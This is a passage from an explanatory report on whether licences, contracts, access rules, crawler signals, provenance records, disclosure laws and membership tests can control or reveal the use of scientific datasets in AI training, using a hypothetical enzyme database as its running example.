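| Japan | Allowed | Allowed, unless it unreasonably harms the host, for example by avoiding payment for a version sold for data analysis | None by itself |
| India | Values free; comments probably allowed | Values free; comments allowed under the interim ruling, now under appeal | No opt-out rule |
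| United States | Values free; comments probably fair use | Values free; comments depend on fair use, which is doubtful if the model competes with the database | No opt-out rule |

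## Can a licence or an access rule keep a dataset out of training?

A licence on a public dataset usually cannot keep it out of training, because the law in many countries lets developers train on it without permission. Contracts and approval procedures give the host more control, but they bind only the people who accepted them and slow down the researchers the dataset's makers wanted to help.

### The terms that datasets carry

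A licence gives permission to use something on certain conditions. Many scientific datasets are released under standard terms written by Creative Commons, a non-profit. Its most open tool is CC0, the public domain dedication that the Protein Data Bank uses. Makers who choose CC0 give up their rights as far as the law allows, so they can ask for credit but not require it.

CC BY lets anyone use the material for any purpose if they credit its creator. Other licences add conditions. The non-commercial licence (CC BY-NC) rules out commercial use, the share-alike licence (CC BY-SA) requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to release it on the same terms, and the no-derivatives licence (CC BY-ND) forbids publishing adapted versions. Version 4.0 of these licences covers the EU database right as well as copyright. Older versions generally do not license that right, so a company may need separate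 permission to copy a European database released under one of them.

The Open Database License (ODbL), best known from the free map OpenStreetMap, requires anyone who publicly uses an adapted version of a database to offer that version under the same licence. A work produced from the database, such as a printed map, needs only a notice. It is unclear whether a trained model counts as an adapted database or a produced work.

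Hosts can also write their own terms, such as free use for academics and a fee for companies. MLCommons, an association that develops AI benchmarks, says there is no widely accepted standard contract for sharing AI data. A developer who wants twenty datasets with custom terms may therefore have to read twenty different contracts.

In a primer on AI training, Creative Commons explains that the attribution, share-alike and no-derivatives conditions of its licences take effect only when somebody publicly shares the material or an adaptation of it. The non-commercial condition covers every use that needs permission, starting with the first download.

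| Terms | What they require | When this affects a developer who needs permission |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Nothing | Never |
| CC BY | Naming the makers | On publishing the data or an adaptation |
| CC BY-SA | The same, plus the same licence for adaptations | On publishing the data or an adaptation |
| CC BY-ND | No published adaptations | On publishing an adaptation |
| CC BY-NC | Naming the makers and no commercial use | For the commercial ban, from the first copy |
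| ODbL | A notice, plus the same licence for adapted databases | On publicly using the database or a work made from it |
| Custom terms | Whatever the host has written | Usually from the first copy |

A developer who trains on a CC BY enzyme database and keeps the training file private may therefore have no legal obligation to the database's makers. Publishing the model's weights could change this if the model has memorised protected passages, as the Munich court found with song lyrics. Creative Commons suggests that cautious developers link to the training dataset anyway, release models trained on share-alike material under the same licence, and leave out no-derivatives material. It says these steps probably go further than the law requires.

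### Why the conditions can fall away

A licence gives permission on certain conditions, and a developer who doesn't need that permission can ignore the conditions. Creative Commons wrote its licences this way because it did not want them to restrict anything that copyright law allows.

Suppose the German institute releases its enzyme database under CC BY-NC. An American company that copies only the 50,000 values needs no permission, because nobody owns them in the United States. A French university can rely on the EU's research exception regardless of the licence.

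A French company can use the general mining exception unless the institute has opted out, and the licence alone does not count as an opt-out. Creative Commons took this position in a statement that the Copyright Society reposted as *Creative Commons' statement on CC licenses*, because its licences do not override exceptions and are meant to allow more than copyright does by default. The institute would have to add a separate opt-out that crawlers can read.

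The non-commercial condition has more force in the United Kingdom, where companies have no copyright exception for mining. According to Creative Commons' *Content mining*, a non-commercial licence does not allow mining that needs permission and has a primarily commercial purpose. A British company that wanted to copy the curators' comments would therefore have to ask the institute, although it could avoid this requirement by training its model in Texas.

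CC BY gives a host even less control over training, because it permits commercial use everywhere. Adding an opt-out makes little difference, since a company that has a licence doesn't need the exception. The institute cannot withdraw the licence either. It could publish next year's release on stricter terms, but anyone could still use this year's under CC BY. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Seven Questions About CC Signals* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the millions of papers, books and datasets already under the licence.

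### Creative Commons' advice and its critics

Creative Commons reviewed its licensing advice in light of AI and announced on 3 September 2026, in its *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, that the advice had barely changed. It still recommends the most flexible licence that meets the maker's goals. In *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, a presentation for the organisation, Hollich warns that stricter licences hinder human users "while doing little to prevent AI usage". A no-derivatives licence, for example, stops people from publishing translations. In its *CC License Guidance*, Creative Commons advises makers not to share their work at all if they want to be certain that no AI system uses it.

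Creative Commons' *Licensing Best Practices for the Sharing of Scientific Data* (2026) recommends only CC0 or CC BY. It also recommends that hosts attach six pieces of machine-readable metadata, including the author, a link to the source and the text of the credit. The aim is to make datasets easy to combine without losing track of where they came from.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, objected that this advice leaves no non-commercial option and lets corporations train on the data. Downes (2026) also found it hard to reconcile with the organisation's criticism of AI companies elsewhere and its interest in charging for crawler access.

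Decker, a professor at Birmingham Business School, wants UK research funders to consider non-commercial licences for papers. She argues that researchers chose open access to reach human readers, not to supply free training data to companies with billions in investment. She also suggests that licences could require AI tools to cite their sources. Some readers replied that taxpayers had already paid for the research and that open access had always meant accepting uses the authors dislike. Decker answered that foreign students' fees, rather than taxes, pay for much of the research in British business schools.

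Decker's complaint about fairness is reasonable, but non-commercial terms would not achieve much. They would stop companies from relying on an express permission, and they would matter in the United Kingdom, but they would not affect fair use in the United States or the EU's mining exceptions. Decker found at least half of her articles in the pirated collection that Meta used to train its models, so the licences on them had made no difference.

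Creative Commons' *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* reports a concern among researchers in Africa that CC0 and CC BY let global companies profit from African language datasets while the communities that produced them get little recognition or return. Funders often insist on one of these two licences. One alternative is the NOODL licence, connected with the University of Pretoria's Data Science Law Lab, which gives users in developing countries easier terms than users elsewhere.

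Recorded stories and written sentences usually contain original expression, so a copyright licence protects a language dataset better than it protects a table of reaction speeds. A company relying on fair use could still ignore the licence's conditions.

Creative Commons considered rewriting its licences but decided against it, for two reasons given in its *Update on CC Signals*. Users rely on the licences never reaching beyond copyright, and licence holders disagree about AI too much for one new text to suit them all. Some members of the open movement see any attempt to control uses outside copyright as a betrayal, while others think it is essential.

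### Contracts over unprotected data

A contract can restrict the use of facts that nobody owns, because the user's duty comes from a promise, not copyright. The leading European case is *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015). PR Aviation ran a website that compared flight prices and took Ryanair's prices from the airline's own site, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes.

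PR Aviation relied on the EU's database directive, which prevents owners from using a contract to forbid normal use or small extracts. The Court of Justice held that these limits apply only to databases the directive protects. If neither copyright nor the database right covers Ryanair's data, the airline may restrict their use by contract, subject to national law.

The ruling can leave the owner of an unprotected database with more control than the owner of a protected one. If the German institute has a database right, it cannot stop lawful users from taking small parts of the database or stop universities from mining it. A host without any right might be able to forbid both. The point about mining is untested, however, and extends the Court's reasoning to a later directive.

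US law is less settled. The federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright, and contracts fall under state law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company had spent more than $10 million combining telephone directories into a database. It sold a cheap version for non-commercial use only, and a customer put the listings online for profit. Copyright protected these listings no more than those in the *Feist* case, but the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the terms. It reasoned that the contract did not create a right equivalent to copyright because it bound only the people who made it, while copyright binds everyone.

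The appeals court in New York reached a different result in 2022. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions, which it had marked with a hidden pattern of apostrophes. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it relied on its terms of use. The court held that federal law overrode the claim, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2024 Judge Alsup, who later decided the Anthropic case, dismissed a claim by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects public web pages. He thought X was trying to create a private copyright system.

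Hosts can argue that because copyright law doesn't cover facts, people are free to make agreements about them. Opponents reply that Congress deliberately left facts free for anyone to use, and that terms imposed on every visitor work much like a right against everyone. This argument is strongest against notices on public websites. Courts would probably treat a negotiated agreement between an institute and one company as an ordinary contract.

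A contract binds only those who agreed to it. A crawler can read public pages without its operator accepting any terms, and a notice at the foot of a page may not bind that operator. In 2024 a Californian judge found that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data from collecting public Facebook and Instagram data while logged out. Hosts that want enforceable terms therefore need to require at least a login.

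The institute can pursue a researcher who accepts its terms and then posts the spreadsheet on another site, perhaps with the wrong licence label, but it has no contract with the companies that download that copy. In the EU, it might use the database right against them.

Creative Commons now plans to use contracts too. In June 2025 it proposed CC Signals, a set of labels that makers could use to tell AI developers their wishes. People it consulted replied that signals without enforcement would not change who has power, so it widened the project. It is writing a standard contract for developers who want bulk access to a collection, such as dataset downloads, and expects to start public testing in early 2027. The contract could attract developers who value reliable files and want to avoid crawling thousands of pages, but it would not bind those who crawl the public site instead.

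### Controlled access and the NIH rule

Controlled access means releasing data only to approved users who accept conditions. It is common for human genetic data, which can reveal a person's identity or health. Horton's *Open access*, a guide to sharing research data, recommends data use agreements for medium- and high-risk data and open licences for low-risk data.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, runs one of the largest systems of this kind. An applicant submits a request that names the project and everyone who will use the data. Approved users agree not to share the data, or anything derived from them, with anyone not named in the request without written approval. They must destroy the data when the project ends.

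In March 2025 NIH applied these rules to generative AI. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on controlled data, including its weights, as a derivative of the data. NIH warns that training, keeping or sharing such a model may disclose the data and so break the agreement. Approved users may still develop models for purposes NIH has approved, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users. They must give up the models when the project closes, although they can ask to renew an expiring project. Typing controlled data into a public chatbot also breaks the agreement.

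Under this rule, a model trained on the data remains subject to the same agreement as the data, so deleting the training files does not end a user's duties. A copyright licence rarely extends to the trained model. NIH also knows who has the data and why, which makes a leak easier to trace. However, the notice concerns generative models, and its effect on a model that only predicts disease risk is less clear.

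The March 2025 notice was meant to be temporary. Two months later, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH asked for advice on how to prevent models from leaking their training data. There was no sign of the promised guidance by late 2026.

In December 2025 NIH proposed a wider policy on controlled access. The draft, NIH (2025), would require controls for several kinds of human data besides genomes, including measurements of all the proteins in a person's cells and images of the head. Open release would generally need participants' explicit consent and a finding that the risk was very low. A repository that only asks users to register would not count as controlled-access. The draft does not cover non-human data, so most of the enzyme database would be unaffected. Comments closed in March 2026, and NIH does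 not seem to have published a final version.

In July 2026, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care issued similar guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which sets out how holders should make such data available to approved users.

Controlled access depends on people keeping their promises and on someone checking that they do. The draft policy acknowledges that the US Government Accountability Office has recommended that NIH monitor compliance more actively. The system also takes researchers' time and money, especially at smaller institutions. AMIA (2026), an American association for medical informatics, warned NIH against rigid security standards that such institutions could not afford. It also asked NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments, since outsiders cannot check a model that its developers are not allowed to share.

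Imputation servers, which fill gaps in one person's genetic data by comparing them with reference data from many other people, offer a possible compromise. Researchers upload their own data and get the result back without seeing the reference data. One server that NIH permits deletes the uploads after seven days. NIH has asked whether approved users should be able to run such servers, provided that they protect them against attempts to extract the underlying data. A similar service could let outsiders query a trained model without receiving its weights.

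### Signals to crawlers

Hosts of public data can tell crawlers what they may collect. They usually do this with a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that particular bots should avoid and can include a request to slow down. Some sites also put "NoAI" tags in their pages. Neither signal stops a program from downloading a page, so both depend on crawler operators choosing to obey them.

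In the EU, robots.txt may count as an opt-out, which the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect. ERCIM News, a European computer science magazine, suggests that the Act's reach beyond the EU could give such opt-outs worldwide effect. In the United States, robots.txt has no comparable legal role.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, thinks some companies follow good practice most of the time, but sees growing evidence of new bots that do not. Amell (2025), a researcher at the Canadian Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, relays similar complaints from museums and libraries, many of which had seen AI bots ignore robots.txt. These reports come from affected sites, and bots can use false names, so the reports can't be used to calculate a reliable compliance rate for any company.

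Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, but a firewall can enforce the same restrictions. It can check whether a visitor behaves like a person, limit how fast the visitor downloads pages, or block it. Voelker, Zhao and Savage (2025) note that few available tools can resist a determined scraper with plenty of resources. Blocking therefore makes a dataset harder to copy, which may deter a casual crawler but not a company that particularly wants the data.

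A newer proposal, Really Simple Licensing, adds machine-readable terms to robots.txt, including any charge for crawling. Amell quotes James MacGregor of the Canadian Research Knowledge Network, who found it intriguing but noted that AI companies had so far been quiet about it.

### What crawlers cost repositories

Repositories began looking for better defences because bot traffic was overwhelming their servers. In April 2025 the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed its members about bots and received 66 responses, 44 of them from Europe, Canada and the United States and only two from Africa (Shearer and Walk, 2025, *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*). More than 90% of respondents had encountered aggressive bots, often more than once a week, according to Knowledgespeak's *COAR survey highlights disruption caused by AI bots in open repositories*.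 *Impact des crawlers IA sur les archives ouvertes* (Raskinet) reports that 80% had repeated service interruptions.

These figures are a rough guide at best, because few repositories responded and those that had suffered outages had more reason to answer. NISO's *AI Training Bots and Cultural Heritage* (2025) reports a similar survey of 43 galleries, libraries, archives and museums, 39 of which had seen a recent rise in traffic. The survey's organisers warn in GLAM-E Lab's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* that their results almost certainly have a strong response bias. Still, the surveys establish that the problem is widespread and affects several continents.

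The bots do damage largely because badly written ones follow every link on a repository's site at once, while a person visits a few pages. Repositories often let users filter a search by author, year and subject, and each combination of filters produces another link, so a few thousand files can generate millions of pages. Amell describes bots that get stuck in loops, request thousands of dead links and speed up whenever the server has spare capacity.

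In 2023 a bot briefly cut off access to the Internet Archive worldwide while trying to copy the text of its scanned documents in bulk. The Archive did not trace the bot to an AI company. MacGregor, whose network looks after 65 million images of Canadian historical documents, says that people who cannot program can now have AI write a crawler for them and may not know how to run it responsibly. Some of the load on archives therefore comes from ordinary users, possibly including researchers.

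Defences also have drawbacks. Extra server capacity is expensive and soon fills up, and blocking network addresses fails when the bots switch to new ones. Commercial filters work better but also turn away useful programs. The Internet Archive, for example, could no longer save copies of open-access pages from MIT Press because Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, blocked it. According to UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* (2026), this matters so much to repositories because most people find their contents through search engines and other indexing services, which also use bots. Goldenberg-Hart's *Dealing with AI Bots* reports that a group COAR set up to recommend solutions concluded that there is no "silver bullet".

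### Restriction and the loss to research

Heavy traffic does not by itself justify closing a dataset. A host can offer the whole dataset as one file, so that well-behaved developers don't need to crawl the site. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, sells heavy users a separate service with reliable, consistently formatted data. A crawler that ignores robots.txt may overlook the file too, so the host will still need to limit download speeds, but it can apply those limits to everybody without changing what people may do with the data.

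The stronger argument for restriction is that people may stop sharing if they feel exploited. Creative Commons now accepts that conditional access is sometimes better than none. But the argument relies on a prediction about scientists' behaviour, and most researchers in the 2025 State of Open Data survey still supported open data. It is more convincing for communities that have never had much say in how others use their languages or genetic data.

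Restrictive licences mostly affect people who respect them. A university spin-off might avoid a non-commercial dataset, while a large company relies on fair use and trains on it anyway. Datasets with different licences are also harder to merge. Nobody can publish a database that adapts both CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC material, because the share-alike licence requires the result to be open to commercial use and the non-commercial licence forbids it. Enzyme models often need data merged from several databases, so one restrictive source could block the publication of the whole training set.

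Data left out of AI training may also have less influence on science. A commenter on the Scholarly Kitchen article warned that restricted data risk being "forgotten" when others build collections and train AI. The results could be biased against the groups that the restrictions were meant to protect. This is plausible for genetics, where a model trained mostly on one population often predicts poorly for others. The data still need not be public, because NIH-style access lets approved researchers include them.

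For human data, the risk to participants usually justifies an approval process. The enzyme database contains nothing that could harm a person, and its makers would gain little from a non-commercial label. The institute could keep the web pages open under CC BY, limit download speeds and ask bulk users to log in and accept a contract. It would then have a list of the companies that downloaded the full file and agreed to the contract.

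The arrangement would be weakest against a company that got the data without logging in. MacGregor thinks it can be nearly impossible to prove that a language model was trained on a particular collection, so the institute might never know it had a claim.

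## Do records show which datasets a model was trained on?

Records usually don't show which datasets a model was trained on. Most people who share models publicly do not name any training data, and a dataset that several people have reshared may have a new name and the wrong licence. Tools for keeping better records exist, but their use is voluntary. The European Union and California now require some developers to publish summaries of their training data, though an individual scientific database would rarely appear in one.

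### How a dataset loses its name

Suppose the German institute publishes its 50,000 enzyme measurements as release 12 under CC BY, a licence that requires anyone who republishes the data to name its makers. The release number is in the file name, and the licence is on the download page.

A university group downloads the file, merges it with two other databases, averages repeated measurements and saves everything as one spreadsheet. The group's paper cites all three databases, but the spreadsheet has no column for the source of each row, so anyone who has only the spreadsheet cannot tell which rows came from the institute. The release number is also lost unless the group writes it down.

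A student elsewhere tidies the spreadsheet and uploads it as "enzyme-speeds-clean" to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. She lists the licence as MIT, a software licence, because her group's code uses it. Her page gives the wrong licence terms and doesn't mention the institute.

A start-up trains a model on the student's file. If the start-up names the file on the model's page, readers will find the student but not the institute. A second company fine-tunes the model on private measurements and names only the start-up's model. A software firm builds the fine-tuned model into a program that helps factories choose enzymes. To find the institute, a user of that program would have to work back through the second company, the start-up, the student and the university group. The search would fail if any of them had left a field blank, even though nobody tried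 to hide anything.

### Wrong licences on hosting sites

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) checked the licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections that developers use to fine-tune language models. A journal version followed in 2024.

The annotators gathered every licence they could find for each dataset on hosting sites and in papers. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's makers had applied to the data itself, because a licence on the accompanying code may not cover the data. They sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, required attribution or had a share-alike condition. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

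Hugging Face listed no licence for 69% of the datasets, and the code-sharing site GitHub listed none for 72%. After the manual search, only 31% still lacked one. So the makers had often stated terms that the hosting site did not show.

Some existing licence labels were wrong. The audit found 432 datasets whose terms allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed 122 of these as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 217. The auditors think this happens mainly because contributors mistake a licence on code for a licence on data. Their count of restricted datasets is disputable because it includes text generated with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid using such text to build competing models, but those terms may not bind people who got the text from someone else.

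The audit is three years old and covers text for training chatbots. Only about 3% of the datasets drew on biomedical sources, so the error rates are weak evidence about the Protein Data Bank or other archives whose curators check each deposit. They are better evidence of what happens when a third party copies scientific data to a general hosting site.

The auditors also found that repackaging often hides where a dataset's contents came from. Developers tend to cite a large collection instead of the datasets inside it. To recover the original sources, volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers by hand.

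### From datasets to models and applications

A February 2026 audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues), followed datasets further down the supply chain, starting with all 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Records for only 7.1% of the models listed a training dataset, while records for about 30% listed the model they had been adapted from.

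The team linked the models to their datasets and then searched GitHub for programs that load those models. After excluding incomplete chains and projects that nobody had marked as a favourite, they had 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, covering 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

They then selected the chains in which all three items had one of three common software licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). These licences allow almost any use, but anyone who passes the material on must include the licence text and copyright notice. A program searched each project's files for both.

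| | Number checked | Includes the licence text | Includes a copyright notice | Includes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Even complete notices were usually dropped when a dataset or model was reused. The audit found 58 cases of a model trained on a fully documented dataset, and the model's files kept the dataset's notice in 16 of them (28%). Applications kept the notice of a fully documented model in 121 of 2,104 cases (6%).

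Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the websites shape these habits. GitHub users expect a project to contain a licence file, while Hugging Face treats the licence as a label on the project's description page. A shortage of lawyers does not seem to be the cause, since only seven of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, had both the text and the notice.

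For scientific data, the audit is better evidence of developers' habits than of licence violations. It left out Creative Commons licences, which let people link to the licence instead of copying it. It also searched for the exact words of each notice, so it counted developers as failing if they cited the dataset's paper but did not copy the notice. The figure for datasets rests on only 58 cases. But the 7.1% figure does not depend on any licence, and it means that most public models have no record of which datasets they were trained on.

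### Datasheets, Croissant files and bills of materials

The oldest proposed remedy is the datasheet, in which a dataset's makers answer a set of questions about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. A datasheet for the enzyme database could warn developers that the values come from experiments at different temperatures. But people have to read datasheets one at a time, which is impractical for a developer who trains on hundreds of datasets. Mahari and colleagues therefore built a tool that generates a "data provenance card", a structured list of sources, creators and licences, like a bibliography. Anyone who merges two collections can join their lists.

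Croissant, a format from MLCommons, puts similar information in a small machine-readable file. It lists the dataset's creators, licence and fields, and gives a checksum for each data file, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. Comparing checksums would show whether a developer's copy is identical to release 12. But the university group's merged spreadsheet would have a new checksum, with no visible connection to the old one.

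A provenance graph fills that gap by linking files to the operations performed on them and the people or programs responsible. For the merged spreadsheet, the graph would lead back through the merging step to the three databases and their release numbers.

Software companies already list every component of a finished program, with its licence, in a document called a bill of materials. The two main standards for these documents, SPDX and CycloneDX, are being extended to AI models and datasets. The enzyme program's bill of materials would list the fine-tuned model, the start-up's model and the data each was trained on.

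Wilkinson, Shpilker and Brewer (2026), of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, combined several of these methods in *SetGo*, a tool for scientific data. SetGo checks a dataset's metadata before publication and scores it against the FAIR principles that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. They tried it on records from four large collections of data on climate, proteins, materials and nuclear fusion.

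All four started with scores between 52% and 57%. They lacked a permanent identifier, a licence in a standard form and a record of their origin. In the climate example, an AI coding assistant ran the tool and asked a scientist for those three items. The scientist entered an identifier, a CC BY licence and the name of the source weather dataset. The score rose from 57% to 91%, and the tool wrote a Croissant file for publication. After similar additions, the other three scored between 81% and 87%. SetGo can also record which models were trained or tested on a dataset, so readers can look up a dataset's models or a model's datasets.

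These scores show how little information was missing, but they are partly circular because SetGo measures the improvement by its own rules. Wilkinson and colleagues have not yet tested whether better scores lead more people to find or reuse the data. The tool also relies on what the scientist types. It checks that a licence is on a standard list but not that the makers chose it, so it would accept the student's MIT label.

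Licences can confuse even specialists. SetGo could not match the terms on the Protein Data Bank-derived data in OpenFold's protein collection to any standard licence, although the archive's own files are under CC0, which is on SetGo's list. The collection may also contain material from other sources, or its record may no longer include the archive's terms.

### Proofs that tie a training run to its data

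Anyone who relies on these records has to trust the person who filled them in. Cryptographic proofs can reduce the need for that trust. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, built a system that lets a developer prove it fine-tuned a public model on the data it declared, without revealing the data.

The developer first commits to a dataset. A program computes a hash, a kind of checksum, for each entry. It then hashes these in pairs and repeats the process with the results until one hash is left. The developer publishes this final hash, and after that it cannot swap an entry without the change showing. It can also prove that a particular entry is in the dataset by revealing one hash from each level. For the 50,000 enzyme entries, that takes 16 hashes, because the number of hashes halves at each level.

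During training, the developer's computer produces a zero-knowledge proof for every adjustment of the weights. Such a proof lets others verify that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. Here, each proof shows that the computer took a batch of entries from the committed dataset and changed the weights by the declared method. The system then combines the proofs into a single proof of four to six megabytes that anyone can check in less than a fifth of a second.

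Producing the proofs takes much longer, about 17 to 31 seconds for each adjustment. A run of 10,000 adjustments would take two to four days if the computer handled them one at a time. The method also uses approximations that make the model slightly worse at predicting text. It works only for a type of fine-tuning that changes a small set of added weights, and proving the full training of a general-purpose model would be far harder.

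If the system works as designed, no undeclared entry changed the weights during the run, but the developer may still have used other data to make the model. The run starts from a public model that may already have been trained on the enzyme database. The developer could also train a separate model on the database, have it generate 50,000 predictions and commit to those as its dataset.

The commitment also fixes the data but doesn't guarantee that their description is accurate. If the start-up declares that it used "enzyme-speeds-clean" under an MIT licence, it can prove that it trained on that file, but the institute's name will still be missing. Such proofs would help a developer show a licensor that it kept to an agreed dataset, but they are little use to an institute that suspects a company of training on its data without declaring them.

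### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers who don't comply.

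The Commission's template for the summary asks developers to name large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of all the public data used for a type of content, such as text. For a developer that used as much public text as Kandpal and colleagues did, about 1,838 gigabytes, the threshold would be about 55 gigabytes. Even with a full page of text for each entry, the enzyme database would be more than a hundred times too small. A big collection of open-access papers would exceed that threshold, but the summary would name the collection and not the laboratories whose results are in it.

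Developers also have to list the web domains from which they scraped the most content, normally the top 10%. The institute has a better chance of appearing on this list, because a site with 50,000 entry pages is bigger than most websites. But the list would show only that a crawler had copied pages from the site, not whether the developer kept them after filtering. If the developer got the pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, the summary would probably name Common Crawl instead. A host that sold the developer a licence might not appear either, since developers only have to state whether they have such agreements and for what types of content.

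California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data in 12 categories, including where the data came from, whether intellectual property rights cover it and whether it contains personal information (Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal, 2026, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*). The law also applies to companies that fine-tune someone else's model. It requires only a high-level summary, so a developer can probably describe its scientific sources in general terms without listing each database.

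Neither law covers a model that only predicts enzyme speeds, because it is neither general-purpose nor generative. California's law might cover a model that generates new protein sequences, since these imitate the training data. Most developers of specialist models therefore don't have to disclose their training data, although they could do so most easily because they use only a few datasets.

### A right to ask

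The last version of a second California bill, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), would have let copyright owners send a developer the registration numbers of their works. The developer would then have had 30 days to search its training data and other records and list any of those works it found.

The search had to be able to find substantially similar copies, including those in other file formats. This could have helped with repackaged data, because a developer might recognise a database's contents even if its name had been lost. Each day of delay would have been a separate violation worth at least $1,000, although the developer would have had 30 days after a warning to fix the problem.

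The bill would still have done little for the enzyme institute. It covered only works on record at the US Copyright Office and certain old sound recordings, which excluded bare measurements and unregistered databases. It also exempted models trained only on freely available public datasets, and models that universities and government bodies develop and use purely for non-commercial research.

AB 412 passed the state Assembly by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025 and two Senate committees in June 2026, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *CA AB412*. The Senate's Appropriations Committee held it back on 13 August. The legislative session ended on 31 August, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so supporters would need a new bill.

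| | EU AI Act | AB 2013 | AB 412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose | Generative | Generative, in commercial use |
| Detail | Large public datasets and the most-scraped web domains | High-level summary in 12 categories | The requesting owner's registered works |
| Would the enzyme database appear? | Perhaps as a web domain | Only if the developer chose to name it | Only if the institute had registered it and asked |
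| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Failed in August 2026 |

### Are work-by-work lists impossible?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposed AB 412 as unworkable. In a letter to a Senate committee, EFF (2026) pointed out that the Copyright Office has no system for searching its records in bulk. One registration may cover a group of photographs or newspaper issues with little information about each, and an owner may register a work after the developer has checked. A single website can also hold millions of posts and pictures with no reliable information about who owns them. In an article republished by Techdirt as *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), EFF added that large companies could hire compliance teams while small developers might give up.

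This is a strong argument against making developers list every copyrighted work they use. But the letter concerned the 28 May version of the bill, which lawmakers then narrowed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced the bill, told a hearing that the amendments removed prescriptive technical language, according to a CalMatters transcript. Under the June versions, a developer had to look for particular works only when an owner asked, and only in its own records.

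That kind of search is feasible, at least for text, because it is a smaller task than removing near-duplicates, as Kandpal and colleagues did. Industry groups still called the bill impractical, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). They feared exposing confidential information and facing large penalties for honest mistakes.

The bill did not require owners to send a usable copy of the work, and a developer cannot compare its training data with a registration number alone. The developer could usually find a copy of published work, and for the rest it could ask the owner for other information it reasonably needed.

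Supporters replied that the existing summaries do not help individual owners. According to the committee's analysis, an owner can find out whether a developer used a particular work only by suing, which many artists cannot afford. Most research institutes cannot afford it either.

The objection is much weaker for scientific datasets, because they are far fewer than individual works and most have a name and a host. Developers of enzyme models already list their databases in their papers. A developer of a general-purpose model could do the same for every dataset it deliberately downloads, as Kandpal and colleagues did for their whole collection. Such a list would miss copies collected through a web crawl or under another name, so dataset owners would still need a way to ask developers to search their training data.

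A search can find only what the developer has kept. AB 412 would have required developers to keep the requests they received, but not their training data. The EU's mining rules may require a company to delete its copies. If the data were gone, the institute would have only the model to examine.

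## Can a model itself reveal which data it learned from?

A model can reveal that its developer probably trained on a large, distinctive collection, but it rarely shows whether one particular entry was in the training data. Working out how much a dataset contributed is harder. The most accurate methods need the model's weights and the complete training set, and for commercial models usually only the developer has both.

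### Testing for a single entry

A model usually fits its training data better than new data, and a membership test uses this difference to infer whether an entry was in the training data. Suppose the German institute uses a company's model to predict the speed of the enzyme recorded as 14, and gets 14.1. The model may have learned from the entry, or it may have inferred the value from similar enzymes. A test that flags every entry with a small error would flag entries that are easy to predict, whether or not the company had trained on them.

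Testers can allow for this by training shadow models, which imitate the suspect model, some with the entry and some without it. Suppose 40% of the shadow models trained with the entry get as close to 14 as the company's model does, against 10% of those trained without it. The company's result is then four times as likely if it used the entry:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if trained with the entry) ÷ P(result, if trained without it) = 0.40 ÷ 0.10 = 4

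The best-known membership inference attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, needs hundreds of shadow models for each record, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). Training that many may be affordable for a small enzyme model but would cost far too much for a chatbot. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that large language models also keep a weaker trace of each record, because they train on more data and go through it fewer times.

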